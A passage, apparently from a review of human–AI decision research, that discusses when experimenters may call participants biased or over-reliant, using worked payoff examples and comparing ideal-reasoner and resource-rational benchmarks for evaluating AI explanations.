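Experimenters who measure a shortfall often also call participants biased or over-reliant. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that this is justified only if participants had enough information to identify the best decision in principle. Participants need to know the possible answers and outcomes, how the experimenter will score each combination, and enough about how the information on the screen relates to the outcome to work out how likely each outcome is. The experimenter should also judge them by the scoring rule she gave them.

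In one example, a participant decides whether to book a flight that may be delayed. She gains $0.50 for booking a flight that leaves on time and loses $1 for booking a delayed one. She loses $0.50 for rejecting an on-time flight and gains $0.80 for rejecting a delayed one. Under these payoffs, she should reject any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay. If the chance is 40%, she should reject the flight, but an experimenter who counted correct predictions would mark that decision as a mistake 60% of the time.

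The same problem affects measures of overreliance that depend on who turned out to be right. In the 200 cases above, the ideal chooser follows the AI in five of the 37 cases where only she was right, and rejects it in 12 of the 57 where only the AI was right. Her relative AI reliance is 0.79 and her relative self-reliance is 0.86. Both scores fall below 1 even though nobody could have improved her decisions, so overreliance measured this way is not necessarily a sign of bad judgement.

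Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 had correct answers and drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave all participants enough information to find the best decision, and another three gave it to some participants. Only seven of the 39 used the same scoring rule to reward and to judge people.

A well-specified problem also lets researchers ask where a participant went wrong. She may start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from what she read, or choose badly given what she believes. A clearer chart can fix a misreading but will not help someone who wrongly thinks most flights are late.

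The requirement to provide enough information makes intuitions harder to study, because when people are given everything they need for a decision, their prior beliefs may have little influence. If experimenters instead rely on participants' own knowledge of flights, they are partly testing whether that knowledge happens to match the data set. Hullman and colleagues propose treating the person's unaided answer as one more piece of information, as in the framework with two recommendations. Her beliefs can then be right or wrong, and the experiment tests whether she weighs her own answer sensibly against the AI's.

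These conditions are needed only to claim that people decided badly. A randomised experiment that doesn't meet them can still show that a chart raised accuracy, but not that people who didn't see the chart were irrational.

### Is an ideal reasoner the right standard?

It seems odd to judge explanations by an ideal agent who has no use for them, since people want explanations because reading and thinking take effort. A clear explanation and a confusing one also have the same value to this agent if they contain the same information, even if one is a single sentence and the other is a table of 200 numbers.

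Hullman and colleagues reply that the ideal agent is a benchmark rather than a prediction of how people behave, and that anyone who rejects it should justify an alternative with equal rigour. *Explanations are a Means to an End* partly develops such an alternative by describing agents with particular limitations. One has correct beliefs but sometimes fails to choose the best action. An explanation can help this agent judge whether the prediction is likely to be right, and therefore whether to follow it. Another knows nothing about how the profile or the predictions relate to the answer. Like the alien imagined by Chacha Chen and colleagues, it benefits only if the explanation itself contains information about the answer.

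A more direct alternative is to weigh effort against the quality of the decision. In resource-rational analysis, which *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) summarises, an agent chooses the strategy that best balances expected results against the effort of thinking. By this standard, a drop in accuracy isn't always a failure. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that when gathering information takes effort, AI advice can lead someone who makes this trade-off perfectly to worse decisions than she would have made alone.

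In an invented example, a participant can be certain of the answer if she checks a profile thoroughly, but she would give up 20 points of accuracy to avoid the effort. Without an AI, guessing is right half the time and is worth 50 points to her, while checking is worth 80 (100 minus 20 for the effort), so she checks. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, copying it is worth 85 and checking is still worth 80, so she copies. Her accuracy falls from 100% to 85%, although she is better off. If an explanation then points her to the relevant lines of the profile and halves the effort, checking is worth 90, so she checks again and her accuracy returns to 100%. The explanation raises her accuracy by 15 points without giving her any new information.

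Calculating this kind of benefit requires an estimate of how taxing each participant finds effort. Experimenters can record how long people take, but a minute of hard thinking may be much more taxing for one person than another. The ideal benchmark doesn't require this estimate, and it is still a valid upper limit on accuracy because no amount of effort can extract more from the information than it contains. It can show how much people could improve on a task, but experimenters still have to test people to find out which explanation makes the information easiest to use.
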